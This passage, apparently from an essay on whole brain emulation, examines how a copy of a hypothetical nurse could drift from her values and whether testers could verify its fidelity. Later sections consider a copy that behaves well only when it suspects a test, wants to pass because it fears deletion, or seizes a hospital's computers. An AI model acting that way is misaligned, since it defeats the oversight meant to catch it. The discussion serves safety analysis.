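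Gwern's plan could run into the same error. If engineers adjusted an emulation until its simulated fMRI resembled Anna's, they would need to know how well it would have matched somebody else's fMRI, or Anna's in the wrong order. Neither result shows that brain data can't constrain values. Recordings of single neurons in the hypothalamus would contain information that fMRI of people reading sentences does not, but nobody has such recordings for humans at anything near the necessary scale.

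### Would a wiring map help with the missing parts?

Benson-Tilsen (2026) opposes most research that aims at human emulation, because half-finished emulations would be valuable to AI companies. A company could enlarge an emulated cortex and train it for profit, with no interest in copying anyone. Benson-Tilsen thinks that solving all the problems would be very good, but that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of them would be quite bad, and that a project is far more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

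One reader replied that a sensible project would emulate flies, mice and small primates first, and that an emulated mouse is no threat to anyone. Benson-Tilsen answered that the danger is that others could multiply the size of the mouse's cortex and train the result.

Byrnes mostly agrees about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, though he holds this view weakly and would want to know the details of each project. He disagrees about mapping the brain's wiring. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so he doubts that a full map would reveal much more about how it learns. A map records the brain at a single moment, so it might show what an animal knows but not how it works out something new. He thinks a map of the steering system would be much more useful. It wouldn't identify which cells produce compassion, but it could show researchers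 which of those few thousand cell groups to study first.

Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded, and expected a published map to make partial emulations much easier to build but do little for safety. They disagree largely about how much researchers could learn about human drives from wiring, and the animal experiments support both sides. In Anderson's mice, lasting aggression was linked both to the strength of connections in the hypothalamus and to receptors that a wiring map would not show.

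If Byrnes is right, a good map could let builders study the drives before they had a working cortex to attach them to, and they would have less need to invent a reward. They would learn from the map how human drives generally work. To give the copy Anna's own drives, they would still have to measure how hers differ from other people's.

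## Do small errors stay small as an emulation learns, is copied and is enhanced?

Suppose the builders measure Anna's own drives well, and her copy wakes up almost exactly like her. The copy then learns from its work, its owners copy it again, and somebody may try to make it cleverer. Any of these could reduce the remaining errors or increase them. Nobody can observe this yet, so the arguments rest on how living brains learn, simple arithmetic, and guesses about what owners would find profitable.

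### Fast changes and slow ones

A brain changes on every timescale from thousandths of a second to decades. According to the 2026 memo on whether emulations could make AI safer, researchers know less about the slower changes, which depend on more complicated molecular machinery. The table combines the memo's timescales with the slow chemistry found in animals.

| Timescale | What changes | How well can researchers model it? |
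|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages, spikes and signals at fast synapses | Well, though they disagree about how much detail each neuron needs |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or tire with repeated use | Fairly well |
| Seconds to minutes | Neuromodulators and neuropeptides sustain moods and drives | Only in a few well-studied circuits |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly; chemical traces link distant events | Partly. Models match laboratory experiments but may not hold for natural activity |
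| Hours to days | Sleep stabilises memories; gene activity and hormones rise and fall | Poorly |
| Days to weeks | New synapses grow and old ones disappear | Poorly |
| Months to years | Skills, attachments and character develop | Hardly at all |

The slow processes are hard to study because researchers cannot image the same synapses in full detail more than once. Neurons in a dish are easier to follow, but they may not behave as they would in a brain.

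To work out the update rules, researchers would need a huge number of observations, each recording a neuron's type, its starting state, the inputs it received, and how it changed over a given number of hours. The memo suggests growing neurons, stimulating them, and destroying them at set times to read their molecular state. Nobody knows how many measurements this would take, but the memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

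In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad proposes practising on organoids, which are small, lab-grown clumps of human neurons. A team could record a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording. Another participant pointed out that an organoid doesn't do anything, so there is no behaviour to check. Researchers could teach a worm where to forage before scanning it, then see whether the emulation remembered. They could also test the update rules by teaching the emulated worm something new and comparing its progress with that of living worms.

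According to the memo, people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in their update rules, so the field might have to pay for this research only once. That seems plausible for the general form of the rules. But genes affect the proteins that carry out the rules, and the memo itself suggests working out each person's rules from that person's own proteins. If the builders gave Anna's copy average rules instead, it would have her memories but learn from new experiences as an average person does.

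### What could a frozen emulation do?

Builders could postpone the problem by leaving the update rules out, as most existing demonstrations do.

The closest human comparison is Henry Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953 a surgeon treated his severe epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain, along with nearby tissue. Afterwards he could hold a conversation and keep a number in mind by repeating it, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. He still knew who he was and remembered his childhood.

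A frozen copy of Anna might seem much like the original in a short conversation. It could read a patient's chart, answer a moral question or find a mistake in a brief document. But it could not get to know the patient, or notice that a colleague's story on Thursday contradicted what he had said on Monday. That would be a serious handicap for a safety reviewer, because one suspicious act may mean little until the reviewer connects it with another. The copy could keep written notes, but it would have to reread them every time and would never become familiar with their contents.

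Molaison's brain was far from frozen, though. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he never remembered having tried it. Most of his synapses could still change, and his neurons could still adjust how readily they fired. A frozen emulation could do neither, so any neurons that started out slightly too excitable would stay that way.

An emulation's operators could restart it from the original scan whenever it began to behave strangely. Each run would start with the same errors, without any picked up in earlier runs. If the copy was a little too harsh at the start of one run, it would be exactly as harsh at the start of the next, and anyone who had noticed could allow for it.

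### Why wrong learning could be worse than none

An emulation that learns by slightly wrong rules could end up much further from its source than a frozen one, which can't learn at all. Suppose Anna once gave a patient the wrong dose and has double-checked every dose since. Her copy is just as careful on its first day, but its learning rules make fear fade slightly too fast. Each uneventful shift weakens its caution more than it would have weakened hers. After a year it checks only the doses that look odd, while a frozen copy would still check them all.

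The copy's choices also affect what it learns next. If an error in one synaptic rule makes comforting frightened patients a little less rewarding for the copy than it was for Anna, the copy may spend less time with them. It would then get less practice, become worse at comforting people, and find it even less rewarding.

The 2026 memo compares an emulation with wrong update rules to a person who has taken a drug for years. People would still recognise it, but its personality and the way it learned and handled emotion would be different. As evidence, the memo cites the large effects that small molecular changes have on living people. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. A change to a single building block of COMT, an enzyme that helps break down dopamine, measurably affects how people think. Lack of sleep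 badly disrupts memory storage.

Only some of this evidence concerns update rules. Benzodiazepines strengthen fast inhibitory signals between neurons, and antidepressants and COMT change how much serotonin or dopamine is available from moment to moment. A frozen emulation could have errors in these too. The effect of sleep is a clearer example of disrupted learning. The drug comparison is still useful because drugs can change a person without leaving them obviously broken.

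The memo also mentions that wrong rules might push an emulation into states that no living brain could reach. Experience with drugs or illness would then be little help in predicting what the emulation would do.

Benson-Tilsen describes a similar failure in an emulation whose builders had used machine learning to fill the gaps in its learning rules. It might be just like a human for, say, 30 seconds, then slowly diverge as it applied rules that made it good at learning but did not come from a brain. Over time it would become more and more alien. A conversation with such a copy of Anna would mostly draw on what she had learned before the scan, but the longer the copy ran, the more its behaviour would depend on what it had learned since.

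### How daily errors add up

How far a copy drifts depends greatly on whether its errors all point the same way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Anna's concern about hurting strangers is 100 on some scale, and that faulty learning moves her copy's score by 0.1 points a day, or 0.1% of where it started. After *n* days, the typical distance from 100 is

**random direction: 0.1 × √*n***

**same direction every day: 0.1 × *n***

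After 1,000 days, random errors have mostly cancelled out, leaving the copy about 3 points from where it started. If every error points the same way, they add up to 100 points, so a copy that always moves downwards no longer cares about strangers at all. (If it instead loses 0.1% of whatever concern remains each day, it still has about 37 points left.)

Real errors would probably be mostly random, with a slight bias in one direction. Suppose the bias is 0.01 points a day, a tenth of the daily random error. It would be almost impossible to detect in the first week. But after 100 days it would have moved the copy about as far as the random errors had, and after 1,000 days it would have moved the copy 10 points, compared with about 3 from the random errors.

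The faster an emulation runs, the less time other people have to notice that it is changing. According to the memo, early emulations could run at up to about five times human speed. At that speed, 1,000 days of the copy's life would pass in 200 ordinary days. If a husband saw the copy once a month, it would live through five months between visits.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Salamon treats speed as an advantage. If one project were four years ahead of its rivals and could run emulations a thousand times faster than people, the emulations would have 4,000 years to design careful safety measures. But over 4,000 years, or about 1.5 million days, even purely random errors would move the copies by about 120 points at the rate in the example. At the memo's speed, the same lead would give them only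 20 years, and random errors would move them by about 9 points.

### What could pull a copy back?

These sums assume that nothing ever corrects an error. If something removed 1% of the accumulated gap each day, errors that all point the same way would carry the copy no more than 10 points from Anna, because at that distance the daily correction cancels the daily error. If the errors were random, it would usually stay within 1 point of her. Living people may have a similar correction, since their answers to questions about values mostly fluctuate rather than change steadily. A fairly weak correction could therefore prevent most of the damage, provided it pulled the copy back towards Anna.

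Memory might help a copy of Anna notice that its values have changed. It remembers her giving up a day off to sit with a dying patient, and might realize that it would no longer do the same. But it might also decide that she was too soft. Because it stores new memories using the same faulty rules, its picture of how it usually behaves would gradually come to match its changed behavior.

Habits would also slow the drift. Anna's honesty is so well practised that a small change in her drives would not undo it in a week, though a learning rule that processes rewards incorrectly would eventually weaken it.

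Other people may be better at correcting errors, because their values don't depend on the copy's software. Colleagues object when someone becomes careless or cruel, and most people care what their colleagues think. That protection weakens if the copy runs too fast for ordinary conversation or works mainly with other copies of Anna. Copies with the same fault would drift in the same direction, so they wouldn't notice anything strange in one another.

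An emulation's owners could save it as a file and later restore that version, which is impossible with a living person. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. Salamon suggests restarting an emulation from disk if its feelings have changed, and adds that a dictator could use the same method to control people's goals.

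Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a system based on this idea. Owners would test copies of one saved state thoroughly, using psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. They would put approved copies to work briefly, delete them before their values could change, and start fresh copies from the same state. In the example above, a copy restarted every ten days could drift by at most 1 point.

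In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that short-lived copies of a single master version would be much less inventive, because learning would be lost. Copies adapted to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they know into one mind. He also doubts that values can be separated neatly from the rest of a mind, so finding and removing changes in them could be expensive.

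Shulman would keep useful knowledge by saving a new version after the copy had learned something, but that version would also contain any drift that had occurred. After a hundred ten-day steps, each starting from the version saved at the end of the last, Anna would have accumulated 1,000 days of drift along with 1,000 days of learning. Her owners could prevent this by always restarting her from the same version, but she would then lose what she had learned.

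Before approving the copy's latest plan, they could still wake the version of Anna from the first day and ask what she thought of it. She would not share any errors the copy had picked up since, but she would have all the errors of the original scan. She also couldn't always tell whether the later copy had gone wrong or had learned something she hadn't.

### Choosing the most useful copy

Restarting controls drift only if the owners restore a version because it is faithful to Anna. They might restore it because it works hardest.

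Shulman describes how the owners of emulations could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all, and use the best performers as templates for the next generation. They would delete the rest to free up computing power. They could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most of the altered copies would be impaired or mentally ill, but a few might work better, and the owners could duplicate those as often as they liked.

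Selection of this kind can turn harmless random variation into steady change. Suppose an owner makes 1,000 copies of Anna whose readiness to refuse a bad order varies by about 1%, and keeps the one that gets the most work done. Suppose also that copies readier to refuse tend to get slightly less done, with a correlation of −0.3. The best of 1,000 typically produces about 3.2 standard deviations more than average, so its readiness to refuse will be lower by about 0.3 × 3.2 × 1%, or 1%. If every round brings fresh variation of the same size, 50 rounds would reduce that readiness by nearly half, even though nobody intended to make Anna more obedient.

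Competition could make owners accept such changes even when they noticed them. Shulman assumes that owners keep adding copies until an emulation earns barely enough to rent its own hardware. A slightly more productive version could then replace the others by outbidding them for computers. If an alteration made emulations more productive but risked driving them insane or changing their values, an owner who refused it might go out of business.

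Shulman's earlier essay *“Evicting” Brain Emulations* (2008) explains why owners would also want compliance. Shulman imagines millions of copies of a programmer called Alice running in a Google data centre. When a new programming language becomes popular, copies of Bob, who knows it, can do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and they know that Google is about to switch them off. Shulman doubts that ordinary people would accept this quietly, and expects owners to lose their property unless they can reliably make emulations obedient, by force or by controlling what the emulations want.

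The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar conclusion by considering the owners' incentives. He argued on Econlib (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend money frightening them into compliance, and that emulation would be a quick way to produce them.

Selection could also have good effects. Shulman recommends carefully choosing, testing and training early emulations to make them more benevolent, and a hospital might keep the copies its patients trusted most. The result depends on what owners measure. A hospital can count discharges every day, but may learn only after a disaster which copies would have spoken up about a dangerous order.

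Cost would limit all this at first. At $40,000 an hour, near the middle of the memo's range, running 1,000 copies through one 40-hour working week would cost $1.6 billion. Early owners could afford to compare a handful of variants, but not to breed from thousands. The world Shulman describes needs much cheaper computing, so selection threatens later emulations more than the first ones.

### Why Hanson expects emulations to stay human

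Hanson imagines a similar economy, with wages close to the cost of hardware and fierce competition among copies, but he expects its workers to remain recognisably human, mainly because brains are too complicated and poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares emulation to running an old program on a new computer by imitating the old machine. Someone who does this without understanding the program cannot easily redesign it. Hanson allows for perhaps a thousand useful small adjustments, but not for a new kind of mind.

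Owners would therefore improve their workforce mostly by choosing which people to copy. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand or so most productive people. He predicts that they would tend to be clever, conscientious, agreeable, married and religious, and to get up early. They might work 12 hours a day. These are all human traits, though few people have all of them.

He also thinks employers would need obedience less than Shulman supposes. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and property rights and contracts kept most of them cooperating without devotion to a shared higher cause. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that the copy's life would end when it could no longer cover its costs. Human minds are already well adapted to loyal teams, so making them much more selflessly loyal would probably weaken something else, such as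 mental agility. Low wages would also leave a slave owner with little profit.

Most of Hanson's emulations would also have little time to drift. Owners would make many of them at the start of a working day and end or retire them at the end of it. Those that ran for centuries of subjective time would become less flexible, as he thinks all complex adaptive systems do, and younger minds would replace them.

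The blogger Scott Alexander finds this too optimistic. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, Alexander expects owners to use every available adjustment, leaving emulations "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". The two disagree largely about how much a small adjustment can do. Experience with living people favours Alexander on this point, since one pill can change how much money people demand to hurt a stranger. A thousand changes of that size, all chosen to raise output, could alter someone profoundly even if no one understood how the brain works.

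Even if Hanson is right, his argument implies only that human nature in general would survive, not that Anna's values would. If owners replaced her copies with copies of a more productive nurse, every emulation in the hospital would still be recognisably human, but none would be a copy of Anna. Hanson himself expects emulations to reject many of today's values, much as people today have rejected many of their ancestors' values.

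### Making a copy more intelligent

Some safety proposals would deliberately change emulations. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* considers four ways to give good motives to a machine far more intelligent than people. Programmers could write the motives down, restrict the machine to modest goals, or give it a procedure for working out what it ought to value. The fourth, *augmentation*, is to take a mind that already has decent motives, such as an emulation of a good person, and make it more intelligent.

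In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher summarises the arguments for and against augmentation. It looks attractive if the other three methods prove too difficult, because nobody has to translate human values into code. It would also be the only method available if enhancing human minds were the only route to superintelligence. But each enhancement might exaggerate existing flaws. Danaher remarks that a superintelligent Florence Nightingale might be wonderful, but a superintelligent Hitler would be a nightmare. Enhancement might also corrupt someone who started out kind. For example, a vastly more intelligent person might become convinced that having children is wrong and that it would be best if humanity died out.

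Such a change might not always be an error. If enhancement only helped Anna's copy to think more clearly, Anna might have reached the same surprising conclusion herself with more time and more facts. But if the same procedure had weakened the copy's affection for people, the copy might be easier to persuade with clever arguments against humanity. An observer who heard only the conclusion could not tell which had happened.

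The 2026 memo is pessimistic about making an emulation more intelligent without changing its personality. Small chemical changes already alter personality, and making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention. The memo predicts that the effects would be harder to interpret in a brain than in an AI system whose designers control its structure. Salamon compares the brain to tangled computer code that nobody designed to be easy to improve, and warns that once people start editing, "the brains can become inhuman fast".

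James Miller's book *Singularity Rising* explains why the toughness of living brains may be misleading. People can usually think normally after a blow, an infection, a change in temperature or a stream of strange information, because brains evolved to withstand these things. Miller warns that moving a brain into a computer might introduce changes that brains never evolved to withstand. The same goes for enhancement, since none of Anna's ancestors had to stay compassionate while their cortex grew to ten times its size.

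A cautious team could enhance a copy in small steps. After each step, the copy could look for changes in itself, and the team could ask earlier versions whether they still approved. This would catch sudden changes better than gradual ones, since each version might accept a successor that was only slightly less kind than itself. The original Anna could judge the total change, but after enough steps she might not understand what her successor was planning.

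### Who can edit the drives?

Byrnes thinks people's understanding of an emulation matters as much as its accuracy. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he imagines a file that perfectly simulates one clever, kind adult but that nobody can interpret. Random changes to the file would usually just break it. He considers this very good for safety, because people could run many fast copies and let them take their time over AI research, but could do almost nothing else with them.

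If an emulation were built on a real understanding of the brain, its owners could find the innate drives and replace them. An accurate original copy would then offer a safety project little protection, because the owners could quickly remove the compassion from even a perfect copy of Anna.

A copy that nobody understood would be only partly protected, because Shulman's method of trying variations and keeping the best requires only enough working variants and the money to test them. Drift would also be harder to repair. If nobody knew which part of the file produced Anna's concern for strangers, engineers could restore it only by going back to an old version and losing everything the copy had learned since. Knowing which part it was would let them restore her concern directly, but would also let them reduce it.

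Byrnes would like to believe the unreadable file is possible, but he doesn't expect anyone to be able to build it. When people assure him that "we" would use that understanding only for safe purposes, he asks who "we" are. A secret project with good internal controls might hold back, but he thinks it would be hard to keep its results secret for long. If they became public, he expects others to try all sorts of dangerous modifications.

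## Could anyone verify that an emulation's values match?

People would want evidence that Anna's copy cares about what she cared about before trusting it with patients or with the oversight of a powerful AI system. The scan destroys Anna's brain, so testers can't put her and the copy in the same situations and compare what they do. They can use only what somebody recorded while she was alive, such as her brain activity, her answers to questions, and other people's memories of her. If nobody ever found out how she would respond to a large bribe, nobody can compare the copy's response with hers.

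A team would therefore have to plan its tests before the scan and guess which of Anna's values would matter. Afterwards it could compare the emulation's structure with the scan, compare its activity with recordings of Anna's brain, test its behaviour, or ask the copy and her friends whether anything had changed. The field has no agreed standard for any of this, which Zanichelli and colleagues list among the three main challenges for emulation research. They want tests that go beyond predicting neural activity and include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances.

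### Does the structure match the scan?

Software could check every neuron and synapse in the emulation against the scan. This would catch corrupted files and missing fibres. But the builders would have made the emulation from the scan, so anything the microscope missed would be absent from both, and the check would not detect it. An emulation with no oxytocin receptors would pass if the scan had not recorded any.

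*Connectomes*, a review of what wiring maps are good for, describes a simulation built from such a map as a twin of the wiring only. Modellers have to add assumptions about everything else. Shiu's fly model, for example, relies on synapse counts and predicted neurotransmitters. Mistakes in either would distort the simulated activity, even if the wiring matched the scan perfectly.

Builders could make the check more useful by measuring some of the details they would otherwise guess. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, davidad suggests using slow, protein-labelling microscopy on samples from every brain area to learn how each neuron type's shape relates to its receptors. If the relationship were reliable, a faster X-ray scan could cover the rest of the brain. A team could hold back some labelled samples, predict their receptors from shape alone, and see how far off the predictions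 were. davidad sees no way to test the idea without measuring receptors directly.

Suppose testers found that the predictions were wrong by 5% on average. They would still have to run the emulation to find out whether an error of that size makes Anna's copy less generous.

### Does the activity match Anna's?

Builders can use recordings of a living brain both to adjust a model and to check it. A fair check needs recordings they never used for adjustment, because a model with enough settings can fit almost any data it is tuned on. The best electrodes can record several thousand neurons at once. If surgeons recorded 5,000 of Anna's neurons, that would be about one in every 17 million.

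In some circuits, recording a small sample of neurons may be enough to predict the activity of the rest. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used simulated "teacher" networks to stand in for real brains. A "student" network had its teacher's wiring but not the settings of each neuron, such as how strongly it responds to its inputs. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers used real fruit fly wiring, one from a circuit that controls movement in larvae and the other from a circuit that tracks an adult's head direction.

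The students predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but their predictions failed without the wiring. The number of recordings needed depended on the *dimensionality* of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in which the neurons rise and fall together, and not on the number of neurons in the network. Suppose a thousand neurons share three patterns, and the wiring largely determines how strongly each neuron takes part in each. A modeller could then record a few well-chosen neurons, work out how strong each pattern was at any moment, and estimate the activity of the rest. The theory can also be used to identify the most informative neurons to record.

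Wiring alone can predict some features of neural activity but not others. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, researchers built models with the fly's wiring but random settings for the neurons and synapses. These models correctly predicted whether cells responded more to light or dark, but were poor at predicting which direction of motion cells responded to most. They predicted both well only after the researchers trained them on a visual task.

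If Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result carried over to people, recording a few thousand neurons might reveal a lot about whether an emulation's guessed settings were right. But the teachers and students were both simulations, and they differed only in the settings of their neurons. An emulation could also be missing a whole process, such as slow signalling by neuropeptides. Nobody knows how many patterns a human brain's activity contains, and the number probably depends on what the person is doing. Recordings of Anna filling in forms might never include the patterns that appear when someone threatens her son.

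A participant in the discussion of davidad's plan noted that realistic brain waves are weak evidence that an emulation works properly, because almost any neural network with feedback produces rhythms. Testers can learn more by disturbing a circuit than by watching it. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a rhythmic network. The current shifts the timing of the rhythm, and the size of the shift indicates how strongly individual neurons are connected. Testers could compare the copy's responses to stimulation with Anna's, if she had agreed to have electrodes implanted and surgeons had put them in useful places.

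### Can different mechanisms produce the same behaviour?

Most of the evidence about Anna's values would be what she said and did, so testers would rely heavily on comparing the emulation's behaviour with hers. Research on a small circuit in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters shows that such a comparison can miss a lot.

The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in turn, over and over, to move muscles in the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely its settings must be tuned. They simulated a simplified version with three model neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to control the receiving cell almost completely. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different electrical properties. The researchers simulated every combination:

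**135,000 sets of synapse strengths × 150 sets of neurons = 20,250,000 circuits**

The researchers compared the simulated circuits with recordings from 99 real lobsters, using 15 features of the rhythm, such as how long each burst of firing lasted. In 452,516 of the simulated circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within the normal range. Some of these circuits had very different settings from one another. One pair produced nearly identical rhythms even though every setting they compared differed at least threefold.

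Stricter matching didn't help much. Prinz and colleagues chose one typical circuit and looked for others that came within 10% of it on every feature. They found 633, in which most synapses still varied in strength across the whole range tested, but one synapse was weak in almost every circuit that worked. Matching the behaviour therefore revealed very little about most synapses and a little more about that one.

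The simulations also show why a structural match isn't enough. Some circuits had identical synapses but produced completely different rhythms because their neurons had different electrical properties.

Not everyone accepts that real animals vary as much as the simulated circuits. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examined that conclusion in *Models wagging the dog*, in light of their own experiments and models. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many important settings differ between animals by a factor of two to six. But the dispute matters less for emulation than for biology. Even if evolution kept every lobster's settings almost the same, engineers adjusting a model until it behaved correctly could still end up with any of the combinations that work.

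A person does far more than a lobster's stomach, so testers have many more behaviours to compare. Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer of their circuits would have passed if each had also needed to work properly when exposed to neuromodulators. But a human brain also has vastly more settings that could be wrong, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### What happens under stress?

Circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions can behave differently in unusual ones. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built 36 models of the same stomach circuit, each with different settings, and warmed them from 10°C to 25°C. All 36 kept the correct rhythm, though it sped up. But the electrical currents that sustained the rhythm changed with temperature, and changed differently in different models. A current that helped end each burst at 10°C might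 no longer do so at 25°C, so removing it could have quite different effects at the two temperatures. When the researchers raised the temperature further, the models failed in different ways.

Living crabs also differ under stress. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, warmed the neurons that set the circuit's pace. Up to 23°C, the neurons behaved much the same in every crab. Above that, some sped up, some slowed down, and many stopped.

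Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, changed the acidity of the fluid around the circuit instead. A crab's neurons normally work at a pH of about 7.8. The rhythm generally survived from 6.1 to 8.8, but at the extremes the animals differed widely. In two of the crabs, the rhythm became weak or stopped at 5.5, but at 10.4 it was slow and feeble in one and still strong in the other.

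Heat and a change in acidity together can reveal a weakness that neither would reveal alone. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, warmed circuits from 29 crabs in normal, acidic or alkaline fluid. Below 23°C, the circuits' rhythm looked almost the same in all three, but it broke down at lower temperatures in acidic or alkaline fluid than in normal fluid. Someone testing only at 11°C would have concluded that the change in acidity did no harm.

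Neuromodulators can have a similar effect. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* describes experiments on pairs of real neurons that fired alternately. Researchers could produce this rhythm by either of two mechanisms, and the mechanism affected how stable the rhythm was under changes in temperature and neuromodulation.

None of these circuits has values, and a change in acidity is only loosely like a moral temptation. But the experiments show why a copy of Anna with slightly wrong receptors might match her on a quiet ward and behave quite differently when it was isolated, exhausted or in charge of a thousand other copies. They are also mildly reassuring, because the crabs' circuits worked well across most of the conditions crabs normally meet, and an imperfect emulation might do the same in ordinary life.

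Testers should therefore put the copy under pressure, but they would need to know how Anna behaved under the same pressure, and there are limits to how much pressure anyone should put her under. They also couldn't try every combination of stresses, because thirty kinds of stress can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

Another method needs no further information about Anna. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compares artificial networks that have learned the same task by giving them inputs unlike their training data and measuring how much their responses vary. Builders could make 20 emulations from Anna's scan, each with different guesses for the unmeasured details, and look for situations where they disagreed. If all 20 returned a lost wallet but only 11 reported a senior colleague's mistake, the scan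 would not be enough to determine what Anna would do about the colleague. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all 20 might lack the same neuropeptide.

### What does a perfect score prove?

Suppose Anna's copy faces 3,000 independent situations and never once does anything that Anna would not have done. If the true chance of a mismatch in each situation is *p*, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. When *p* is about 0.1%, that comes to only 5%. Testers could therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. As a general rule,

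**highest plausible mismatch rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests, if there were no mismatches**

Even with that result, a copy that made a million decisions could still depart from Anna's values about 1,000 times. Testers would need three million clean tests to lower the limit to one departure in a million decisions. Anna would have to answer all the questions before the scan. At five minutes each, 3,000 questions would take her 250 hours, or about six working weeks, and three million would take about 125 working years.

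Her own inconsistency makes the problem worse. If she repeats only 90% of her answers, even a perfect copy will disagree with her record about one time in ten. Testers can expect complete agreement only on questions where she never wavers, such as whether she would poison a patient for money. On other questions, they would have to look for a fall in the rate of agreement. They would need about 5,700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 89%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and about 560,000 to detect a fall to 89.9%.

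These figures also assume that the tests are independent. Three thousand questions that are variations on 30 dilemmas might provide little more evidence than 30 tests, and finding no mismatches in 30 tests is compatible with a mismatch rate of nearly 10%.

Above all, the limit applies only to situations like those in the test. If one decision in 100,000 gives the copy an opportunity to take over the hospital's computers, a random sample of 3,000 everyday decisions has about a 97% chance of containing no such case. A perfect score would therefore be almost no evidence of what the copy would do with that opportunity.

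Testers could stage that situation. If the copy behaved well in 300 varied versions of it, the testers could be fairly confident that it would misuse fewer than 1% of such chances. That is a poor guarantee for a copy meant to guard against disasters. A million decisions would include about ten real chances, so the risk that the copy would misuse at least one could be as high as roughly one in ten. If the hospital ran 1,000 copies and each made a million decisions, there could be up to about 100 misuses.

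### Can testers trust what the copy and its friends say?

The copy might want to pass a test of its values because it would know that its owners could delete it if it failed. If the scan preserved Anna's memories, the copy would also remember many of the answers she gave beforehand and could repeat them even if its values had changed. Better evidence would come from things Anna did without thinking of them as a test, such as how long she spent with patients who were too ill to complain. She could agree to let the team use her hospital's records without knowing which ones they would choose.

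Testers could control everything the copy saw and heard, and could put the same saved version through thousands of situations with no memory carried from one to another. Neither is possible with a living suspect. Suppose they staged 100 chances to steal drugs for every real one, and the copy could not tell them apart. If the copy would steal at its first chance, there would be a 99% probability that this chance was staged.

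Testers could give an emulation a fake opportunity to misbehave. An unlocked medicine cupboard is easy to fake, but control over a country's power stations is much harder, because a suspicious copy could check whether its commands had the expected effects. A copy that behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested might pass every test and misbehave only when the opportunity was real.

A copy could sincerely believe that its values hadn't changed and be wrong, because it would be judging them with the same brain whose accuracy was in doubt. Testers might catch a copy that lied, but this error would be harder to detect because the copy would believe what it said. The patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex still knew the usual moral rules, so a copy with a similar fault could recite Anna's principles, find that it agreed with them, and honestly report that its values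 hadn't changed. A copy could also make the opposite mistake if it felt strange because it had no body and wrongly concluded that its values had changed.

Anna's friends have memories of her that do not depend on the scan, so they might notice if the copy had stopped asking about other people's children or had become a little too agreeable. But they mostly saw her in ordinary circumstances. They might also badly want the copy to be her, and a husband who has just lost his wife cannot judge that impartially.

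Testers could measure how observant the friends were by giving some versions of the copy a deliberate fault, such as serotonin receptors that respond 5% too weakly. If Anna's husband talked to several versions and could not pick out the faulty ones, his approval of the unaltered copy would be weak evidence that it kept her values. The same method would work for any other test, since a test that misses deliberate faults would probably miss unknown ones too. However, it requires damaging emulations that might be conscious.

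### Practising where the answer is known

When an emulation fails to match its source, the reason may be hard to find. According to a participant in the discussion of davidad's plan, researchers usually look for errors in the simulation, then in the scan, then in the original experiment. If they find none, they have to consider that the model lacks some process nobody has thought of. Endlessly adjusting settings can hide such a gap, so the participant argued that researchers need ways to tell which explanation is right as well as which model fits.

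Anders Sandberg proposed what he calls a "neural pretty printer", which would let researchers practise on a made-up brain whose workings they already know:

1. Build an artificial neural network that performs a known calculation.
2. Convert it into realistic model neurons with ion channels.
3. Fold these into a three-dimensional tangle of cells and fibres, like real brain tissue.
4. Simulate a scan of the tangle with a particular type of microscope.
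5. Try to reconstruct the network from the simulated scan, and compare the result with the original.

Researchers could extend this to values by building a network with a known preference, such as avoiding harm to others even when doing so leaves it worse off. They could then remove slices from the simulated scan, blur the synapses or hide the receptors, and measure how much damage it took to change the reconstructed network's choices. This would be easy to repeat thousands of times. But a simulated brain can contain only the biology its designers know about, so success would not show that the method works on real tissue.

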